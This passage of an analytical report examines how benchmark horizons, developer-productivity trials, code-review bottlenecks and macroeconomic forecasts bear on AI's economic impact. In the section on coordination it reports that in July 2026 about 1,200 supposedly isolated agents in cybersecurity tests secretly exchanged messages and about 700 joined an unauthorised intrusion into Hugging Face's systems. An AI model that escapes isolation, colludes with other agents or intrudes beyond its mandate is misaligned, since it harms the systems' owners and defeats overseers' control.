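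The first of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert into hours, since it combines tests of many abilities, while METR's horizon mostly reflects software work. METR's November result was a 50% horizon of 27 hours, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of about four and a half to seven hours if the usual ratio of four to six holds. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are based on six hours, which is within that range. The larger ratios are based on 26.7 hours, which is about four to six times too long by the same standard, unless that figure describes models much stronger than the public ones METR tested. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are therefore more credible than the larger ratios.

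Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam answers that Anthropic has not released data as detailed and high-quality as OpenAI's, and calls on it to do so. A large lead for Anthropic would mean that the result might not hold for every company, but it would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's own models fall so far short of their benchmark-based horizons.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR tries to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a company's records contain whatever people asked for. If 15% of OpenAI's requests were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about twice as long, and the gap would shrink to about sixteenfold. If 30% were impossible, it would shrink to about sevenfold. Nobody has published the true share, so the size of the correction is unknown.

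The two sides of the comparison may also measure task length differently, because METR times outsiders. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the code, a 12-minute task would take an outsider between one and three and a half hours. This alone could account for a large part of the 33-fold gap.

Requiring a high success rate also widens the gap. At 50% success, the table's October horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is about a twelfth of METR's longest public figure, rather than a thirty-third. The table's 80% horizon also grew more slowly than its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon rose by only about 30% in seven months, which fits the slow growth that Naam reports, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, less than the 3.8-fold growth that a doubling time of 3.6 months implies.

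At OpenAI and Google, the tasks that agents complete with 80% success seem to be ones that would take a person minutes, while benchmarks suggest hours. An employer therefore can't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task that staff can safely hand over to an agent. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap reflects weaker performance on messy work and how much comes from impossible requests and different ways of estimating human time. Repeated reports using the same method and a fixed sample of tasks would show whether the gap is growing.

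### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic and found that progress had roughly doubled in pace, and it attributed most of the change to AI. This is evidence that agents can speed up an organisation's work even while they fail at many long tasks. Mowshowitz puts the interval for the overall estimate at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, slightly wider than the interval for the benchmark measurement alone.

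The finding does not contradict Naam's. An agent that needs supervision on a four-hour task can still run dozens of experiments overnight or repair the tools that delay researchers. OpenAI reports that fewer people now attend the sessions where its teams help colleagues troubleshoot experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Agents that do this kind of work may speed up a project considerably, although none of them carries out the whole project alone.

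The Rundown AI reports that, according to Anthropic's own data, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, a looser standard than OpenAI's unaided success. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

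The least certain part of METR's assessment is how much of Anthropic's faster progress was due to AI. METR could not observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without agents, so it had to judge how much came from computing power, staff and other causes. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it removed material because it wanted to keep confidential information from other AI developers.

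The measured acceleration also depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That account no longer fits the data when unreleased models are included.

Even so, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

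METR measured progress with an index built from benchmarks, so its assessment cannot be used to answer Naam's objection to benchmarks. The assessment is still relevant to whether agents raise output, because Anthropic's researchers are paid to produce better models and the index is one measure of how much the models have improved.

Evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Decrypt reports that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress by October, with its internal index rising at a steady rate. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

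Public data on record results offer a check that does not depend on a company's own index. METR's August note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks records on seven optimisation problems, including training a small language model quickly and compressing a text. Language models had contributed to two of the seven series, but none of the seven showed a clear change in trend. However, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and of mathematical results had clearly sped up.

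## From faster coding to more finished software

Companies buy coding agents to get more or better software, but faster coding leads to that only if people can also review, test and release the additional code. Since 2025, researchers have measured the effect of these agents at several stages of the work, from the time a single task takes to the number of programs that reach users.

### The bottleneck formula

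Suppose coding takes up a share f of a team's work and agents make it s times as fast. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − f hours for everything else and f/s hours for coding, so output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding is 30% of the work and becomes ten times as fast, output rises by 37%, since 1 / (0.7 + 0.03) is 1.37. Even instant coding would raise output by only 43%, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before. The formula goes back to Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper on computer processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites that paper in an analysis of human effort in AI-assisted work.

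The right value of f depends on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study in which 484 Microsoft developers spent 11% of the working week writing code, and another source that puts the share above 60%, including debugging and reorganising existing code. The table shows how much the definition matters.

| Coding's share of the work | Gain if coding is 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
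|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| 30% | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 60% | 43% | 117% | 150% |

Before anyone writes code, somebody has to find out what users need and decide what to build. Afterwards, a colleague usually reviews the change, the team tests it with the rest of the program, and someone prepares a *release*, the packaged version that users receive. Agents can help with all of this, but much of the time goes to waiting for other people, and a customer or busy colleague may not answer any sooner just because the code was ready early.

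The formula assumes that people can spend the time they save on the remaining work. A developer working alone can do that, but one who has to wait for another group's approval cannot. The formula also assumes that the remaining work does not grow. If agents' code were harder to review and test, making the other 70% of the work take a tenth longer, the gain in the first example would fall from 37% to 25%.

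### METR's two trials

The best-known experiment on AI and programming speed tested tools from early 2025, so its main result describes older tools. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers. On average, the developers had worked for five years on the open-source projects in the trial, which were large and had strict standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

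Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of almost 40%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The AI also often lacked context that the developers took for granted because they knew their projects so well. Becker and colleagues did not expect the same result for new projects or unfamiliar code.

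METR (2026) published a follow-up in February, with data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

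One participant admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has two such tasks, plus eight that take two hours each without AI and 10% less with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%, but a trial that includes only the eight short tasks will measure 10%. Other problems were less severe. For example, some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

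METR thinks the selection involved a minority of developers and tasks, so it may not have hidden an enormous effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, corrects for the missing tasks and developers using assumptions that deliberately err on the high side. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with METR's overall estimate of about 6%.

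Workers' estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The same respondents said AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that people take on tasks because AI makes them quick. A researcher who gets an interactive chart in one hour instead of three has tripled the speed of that task, but may never have thought the chart was worth three hours. Even the lower figures may be too high, given how wrong the developers in the first trial were about their own speed. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group.

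### A company that ordered a doubling

Trials of single tasks cannot show what happens when a whole company adopts agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer publicly set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, with a deadline of twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used AI and how much.

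The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These results are good evidence against simple gaming of the target, although longer code is not necessarily more useful.

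To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after first using it. They compared this change with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For instance, if a new user's output rises by 50% while those coworkers' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.2, a gain of 25%. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affects everyone equally, such as a holiday or pressure from management.

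The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The remaining factor of 1.43 applied to all developers at about the same time, mostly in early 2026. It may include benefits of AI that the method cannot detect, such as automated review that speeds up everyone's work. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09 in total.

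Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but developers may use AI more when they have more work to do. Two alternative methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, estimate the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

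The company was also close to ideal for AI because it set no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which was not clearly different from zero. That pattern fits the METR trial, in which developers worked on old, complex projects.

### Review as the bottleneck

The company's human reviewers could not keep up with its growing output of code. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company added AI reviewers to make up the difference. The table shows the share of pull requests that received each kind of review.

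| Kind of review | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, people were still commenting on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21 / 39). The number of reviewers had grown by close to the same factor, so the amount of careful review each person did had barely increased. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment.

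Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and soon after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Both measures are coarse and miss faults that appear months later and code that has become hard to maintain. In terms of the delegation formula, the company reduced the effort of checking, but nobody knows whether more mistakes now go unnoticed.

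Review remained slow where people still did it. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so waiting for reviewers is a more likely cause of the delay than poor code.

Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators",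 the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI close without explicit review.

### From lines of code to releases

A merged pull request is only part of a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the effects of AI further, using public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's records of who used its tools. The data cover more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit code under the developer's supervision; and autonomous agents, which work alone and submit a pull request.

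The researchers matched each new user of a tool with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. They compared how the two developers' output changed, measuring the lasting effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The table shows the effect on lines of code, *commits* (saved sets of related changes) and releases.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations combined |
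|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

People often adopt a tool when they start a busy project, which could inflate these figures. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a software packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run, far below the 109% for interactive agents, so a busy period explains at most a modest part of that gain. The combined column is less certain than the others because it adds up effects on different groups, such as people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025. The data also leave out companies' private software.

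The bottleneck formula can reproduce the combined result. If the rise in commits means that coding became 2.8 times as fast, the formula gives a 30% rise in releases when coding is 36% of the work. If the speedup is measured by lines of code instead, the share is 24%. Both shares are plausible, since they lie between the narrow and broad estimates of coding time. But this is weak confirmation, because some share will fit whenever releases rise by less than coding speed.

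Demirer and colleagues use a stricter model, in which people cannot spend the time they save on later stages. They estimate that extra code can hardly make up for missing human effort at any stage. With their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, close to the 10% they measured for autocomplete. Agents have a larger effect because they also help to organise changes and prepare pull requests.

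More releases do not necessarily mean more use. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* reports that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store grew by 30% in 2025, and was 84% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But downloads grew by just 3% in 2025 and 2% so far in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026), which attributes the surge in new apps mainly to people with little or no coding experience. Such newcomers barely appear in the 30% increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues report, because they could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had published releases before adopting the tool.

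Demirer and colleagues also measured how much people used new apps and browser extensions in the first three months after release. Total use did not rise in Apple's App Store, Google's Play Store or the Chrome Web Store, although the number of new products grew or recovered in all three. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may be hard to find among so many. Ratings and downloads are also imperfect measures of value, since a free app can be very useful to a few people.

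### A lag or a lasting limit

The gap between code and finished software may close as teams reorganise. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output barely changed when management announced the target, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Companies that bought computers between the 1970s and the 1990s also had to reorganise work and train people before the investment paid off. In an interview for Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggested smaller teams, more people on releases and maintenance, and AI that reduces approval paperwork.

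Better models could also close the gap by taking over later stages, but the evidence that each new model raises output is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply among its earliest users after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. A study by He and colleagues found no additional gain for AI users over non-users after that release or two others. Its test was weak because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last of the three releases, and it could not detect improvements that reached both groups.

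Checking and demand could instead set a lasting limit on the gains from faster coding. Whoever is responsible for a program has to understand it well enough to repair it, and people do not read code faster because a machine wrote it. Automated reviewers remove the limit on checking only if they catch the faults that people would have caught. People also have limited time for apps, so even perfect ones would compete for it.

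The limit set by code review looks easier to raise than the limit set by demand, at least for consumer apps. One company has already merged far more code without a visible rise in reversals, whereas downloads have hardly changed despite a large increase in new products. Demand may matter much less for software that companies write for themselves. A warehouse, for example, benefits from automating its stock records even if no one else uses the software.

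Longer records from the same teams would help decide between the two readings. If the gap is a lag, releases should catch up with commits in teams that have reorganised, while failures and repair costs per release stay level. If checking is the limit, releases will either level off or rise along with failures. If demand is the limit, releases will rise without failing more often, but use and revenue will not rise, even a year or two after launch, when people have had time to find the new products.

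Companies could also experiment by introducing automated review in randomly chosen teams and tracking faults for a year. This would show whether less human checking merely postpones the work. Randomly choosing which teams get a new model first would separate the effect of the model from the effect of practice, which neither of the large studies could do.

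## From firms to the whole economy

Software teams are a small part of any economy, so even doubling their output would barely show in national statistics. Economists therefore estimate AI's wider effect by adding up savings on all kinds of tasks. Two of the best-known estimates use the same formula but differ by a factor of ten.

### The formula behind the forecasts

Daron Acemoglu published one of these estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but chose different inputs. It gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years:

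TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

A task is "exposed" if AI could substantially reduce the time it takes, and each task counts in proportion to its contribution to GDP. The last two factors together give the average cost saving, because AI in this model saves labour but not buildings or machines.

With Acemoglu's inputs, $20 of every $100 of output comes from exposed tasks. Using AI is profitable for $4.60 of that, or 23%. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the $4.60, about $2.46, and AI saves 27% of that labour, or $0.66. TFP therefore ends the decade 0.66% higher than it would have been without AI, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year. GDP should rise somewhat more than TFP because higher productivity encourages investment, which is why Acemoglu's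 forecast for GDP is 0.9–1.6%.

The table shows both sets of inputs from the MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows whether better benchmark results could change each input.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Could better benchmark results change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | Yes |
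| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | Partly |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | Yes |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | No |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 | |

The two forecasts differ most in their estimates of exposure, largely because researchers measured it in different ways. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study that judged whether a language model could cut the time each task takes, while Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from one that started with the abilities each job requires. Published estimates ranged from 18.5% for advanced economies to 68% for the United Kingdom, even without considering what later models might do.

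Both forecasts base their estimate of the share of tasks worth automating on a study of computer vision, which found that automation would pay for US firms on 23% of vision tasks at current costs. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. If costs fell by half every year, the share would reach about 80%.

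The estimates of labour savings come from a few experiments. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer-service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel used the 25% gain that the customer-service staff reached later and added a study of programmers, who gained 56%, which raised the average to about 40%. They also treated a productivity gain as an equal cut in labour costs. But a worker who produces 40% more per hour lowers the labour cost of each unit by only 29% (1 − 1/1.4). Using 29% would reduce their forecast from 6.8% to 4.9%.

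### What better agents could change

None of these inputs reflects the agents of 2026. Agents can now produce an acceptable 3D model or repair a large program, whereas a chatbot could only assist with such work, so both exposure and the saving per task have probably risen. Raising exposure in Acemoglu's calculation from 20% to 60% increases the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 2.0%. Also raising the labour saving from 27% to 80% increases it to 5.9%.

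Progress on these two inputs alone can produce only a limited gain. If AI could do 60% of tasks without any human labour, but firms found it worth using on only 23% of those tasks, the gain would be 7.4% over the decade. If firms found it worth using on 50% of them, the gain would be 12.8%, even with a labour saving of 80%.

Benchmark progress affects that share too, because a more reliable agent needs less checking. But the share also depends on local wages, the cost of connecting an agent to old software, and privacy rules. A hospital can't learn from a high GDPval score what it would cost to give an agent safe access to patient records.

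The MIT Stone Center's page also lists inputs from three scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) for the six years to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks and cuts the cost of each use by 26%, compared with 50% and 55% in the extreme one. Diffusion, their term for the share of cases in which people actually use AI, is 20% in the modest scenario and 60% in the extreme one. The table combines these inputs to separate what AI can do from how widely people use it. It uses the simple version of their calculation, which measures cost cuts in logarithms (0.30 and 0.80) and sets labour's share at 60%.

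| | Used in 20% of cases | Used in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Modest capability | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Extreme capability | 4.8% | 14.4% |

Across these ranges, capability matters more than diffusion, since capability multiplies the gain by almost seven and diffusion multiplies it by three. Slow adoption alone is therefore not enough reason to dismiss capability gains. But most of the gain in the bottom right corner requires both greater capability and wider diffusion.

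The OECD's forecasts depend on adoption in a similar way. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that models adoption explicitly, estimates that AI will add 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Another OECD report, quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *AI and Future Growth* (2026), expects AI to add up to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 countries if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did and its abilities expand, but 0.2–0.4 points if adoption is slow. Labour productivity growth in these countries averaged 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, so even the slow case would be a noticeable improvement.

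### New products and faster research

The formula counts savings on things the economy already makes. It leaves out drugs and materials that nobody could make before, and research that produces such things faster. It also assumes that people whose time AI saves will find equally productive work.

These omissions explain much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI developers. If the labour cost of every task fell to zero and firms kept making the same goods in the same way, the same resources would produce about 2.15 times as much, given labour's share of 53.5%. Ten years of growth at 10% a year, the bottom of Dario Amodei's range, would multiply output by 2.6, and growth at 20% would multiply it by 6.2. Growth that fast would require something beyond making existing tasks cheaper, such as a large increase in discoveries or investment.

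Aghion and Bunel argue that automating the production of goods and services speeds up growth only until every firm has adopted AI, while automating the production of ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. However, they point out that when a system proposes millions of new materials, researchers still have to test them. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that AI has sped up AI research, but that field needs few laboratories and no clinical trials, so the same acceleration may take much longer in medicine or energy.

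The forecasts also leave out market concentration, which could make them too high. A few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI requires. Aghion and Bunel argue that similar dominance discouraged new firms and slowed growth after the digital boom of 1995–2005. If the dominant companies keep competitors out this time, the economy may gain less than the savings on individual tasks suggest.

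Acemoglu's forecast is low even for an economist. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many other academic economists expect far larger effects. The disagreement about research and new products is harder to settle than the one about exposure, because experiments on existing tasks cannot measure the value of products that do not exist yet.

### Competence and coordination

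Economists who use the task formula treat AI as a tool inside existing firms. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay published by Google DeepMind's institute in October, considers what happens if agents can form organisations of their own. It argues that economic transformation depends on two thresholds: *competence*, the ability to do individual tasks such as coding or writing, and *coordination*, the ability to work well with others.

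Their formal model is in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals cost more than the division of labour gains. In the worked example, a firm's best size is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score of its members. The best firm has 6 members when c is 0.75, about 17 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. Once c exceeds 1, there is no best size, because every added member raises the output of the average member. AI above this threshold is "supercooperative", and a single AI firm could take over a large market even if its agents were only moderately good at each task.

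The example has 14 workers. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the reverse scores, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are good at helping others work together. Every product needs both skills, so a coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a balanced team reaches 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". With it, a team of uneven specialists can beat an AI that is better than the average person, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses.

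The table shows what happens to wages when AI arrives, in units of what it costs to run one copy of the AI.

| | No AI | AI matches the average person in both respects | AI exceeds everyone at tasks but not in coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders and writers | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 |
| Coordinators | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 |

In the middle column, all 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. People had earned a premium because there were only 14 of them, but firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like for the cost of computing. In the last column, the coordinators earn more than the specialists, even though a test of individual skills would have ranked the coordinators last, because highly competent agents that work badly together need someone to direct them.

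This is the authors' main objection to using benchmarks as economic evidence. Imas, in a note on the project, calls coordination "a capability most benchmarks don't yet track". Even the tests built from paid work mostly score one agent or a small fixed arrangement of agents. If the model is right, those scores could approach 100% without much change in the structure of the economy, and a later improvement in coordination could change that structure quickly.

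Imas and colleagues cite evidence that agents still coordinate badly. In one study, multi-agent systems failed on 41–87% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. In another, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news article on the project, reports that an AI team's output grows with its size to the power of 0.48–0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 39–60%.

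Some of these findings date from 2025, so they may understate what current agents can do. The paper also treats a July 2026 incident as a failure of coordination. During cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents did not do their assigned work, but the intrusion is also a sign that agents can cooperate on a large scale, at least towards a goal of their own.

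The paper uses illustrative numbers, stresses that its scenarios are not forecasts, and acknowledges that its production formula is somewhat ad hoc. The sharp threshold at c = 1 follows from that formula, and real industries may have no such threshold. The model also describes economies that have already adjusted, so it doesn't show when changes would happen. Its most useful result for interpreting current data is that wages fall before anyone loses a job.

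Employment can also fall with little warning. In a variant where people have better alternatives outside these firms, all twelve specialists keep their jobs as AI coordination rises from 0.80 to about 0.85. At that point, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than human ones, and specialist employment drops to zero. In a real economy, industries would reach this point at different times, so employment would fall more gradually. Even so, assuming that flat employment will stay flat may be as risky as assuming that benchmark scores will keep rising steeply.

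### The pace of organisational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it potentially transformative. But they believe the speed at which people and organisations change, more than progress in AI itself, will limit how fast it transforms society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to establish safety. A model that finds promising drugs ten times as fast would at first mostly lengthen the queue for trials.

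They do not think such bottlenecks are permanent, and they want researchers to ask whether computer simulation or new rules could speed up drug testing. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fuller argument. It counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can transform the economy, though it may take decades.

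The history of electricity shows how such a delay arises. Aghion and Bunel describe early factories in which one central shaft drove all the machines, as it had in water mills. Owners who only switched the shaft to electric power gained little, because similar machines still had to stand side by side along it. From the 1910s, small electric motors gave each machine its own drive. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. The gains arrived about thirty years after the technology.

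Aghion and Bunel base a second forecast on this history. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster during the wave of electrification in the 1920s than before the First World War. The digital boom around 2000 added 0.8 points in the United States. If AI has similar effects, they expect it to add 0.8–1.3 points a year to productivity growth, more than their middle estimate from the formula.

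When those gains should appear depends on when the delay starts. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning became the leading approach to AI, and conclude that the effects should arrive within a few years. Someone who counts from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would expect them in the 2050s. The length of the delay is also uncertain, because software needs no new factory buildings and companies can subscribe to an agent.

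Kapoor et al. and Imas et al. agree that solo benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic transformation, but they differ on what could remove the obstacles to it. In Imas et al.'s DeepMind model, AI-only firms can replace old firms that do not reorganise, once agents coordinate well enough. Kapoor et al. attribute much of the delay to constraints outside the firm, such as regulators, courts and professional rules. An AI-only drug company, for example, would still have to wait for patients to complete a trial. Replacement by AI-only firms therefore seems most plausible in lightly regulated digital work, such as software or advertising, and least plausible in medicine or construction.

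### Adoption, revenue and productivity

AI has spread widely among firms, but its effect on output is still hard to see in most of them. In one survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% a year later, yet most managers reported no change in sales per employee over the preceding three years. The adoption rate is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt a department around agents or lets a few employees draft emails with a chatbot.

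Spending gives a better idea of scale. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) puts companies' spending on generative AI in 2025 at $30–40 billion. Even if US companies had accounted for all of it, that would equal only about 0.1% of US GDP, which is about $32 trillion. The benefit to companies could be several times what they spend, and AI developers' revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reached $30.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. But part of that revenue comes from companies that are still experimenting, and a purchase shows only that the buyer expects a benefit.

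Messer reports that the largest cloud companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres, chips and electricity supply in 2025. Building a data centre also adds to GDP at the time, whether or not anyone later uses it for useful work. Faster GDP growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that agents make their users more productive.

Output per hour is closer to what the forecasts are about. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that US labour productivity grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release than in 2015–2019. With the 2010s as the baseline and data up to early 2026, the difference is 1.15 points (2.20% against 1.05%). The 0.7-point estimate is almost the same as Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 points, although theirs is for total factor productivity.

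That match is probably a coincidence. The economy was recovering from the pandemic during the same period, and interest rates, immigration and the mix of jobs all changed. Growth since late 2022 has also varied from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu forecasts would be undetectable for a very long time. These data show that AI has not yet produced anything like growth of 10% a year, but they cannot show which of the two economists' forecasts is closer.

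Weak figures would not prove that AI is failing either. Messer, who founded an AI company, recalls Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up about a decade later. The "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips before it rises, may explain part of the delay. Suppose a firm of 100 people has ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around agents. Its measured output may fall by about 10%, because the statistics don't count the new way of working as a product. If the redesign succeeds, later figures will include the gain but not the work that produced it. But because the J-curve predicts poor results at first and good ones later, it is hard to refute until the later results are due.

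### Jobs and layoffs

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. Someone without a job who stops looking no longer counts as unemployed. If 4 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and one of them stops looking, the rate falls to 3 in 99, although nobody has found work.

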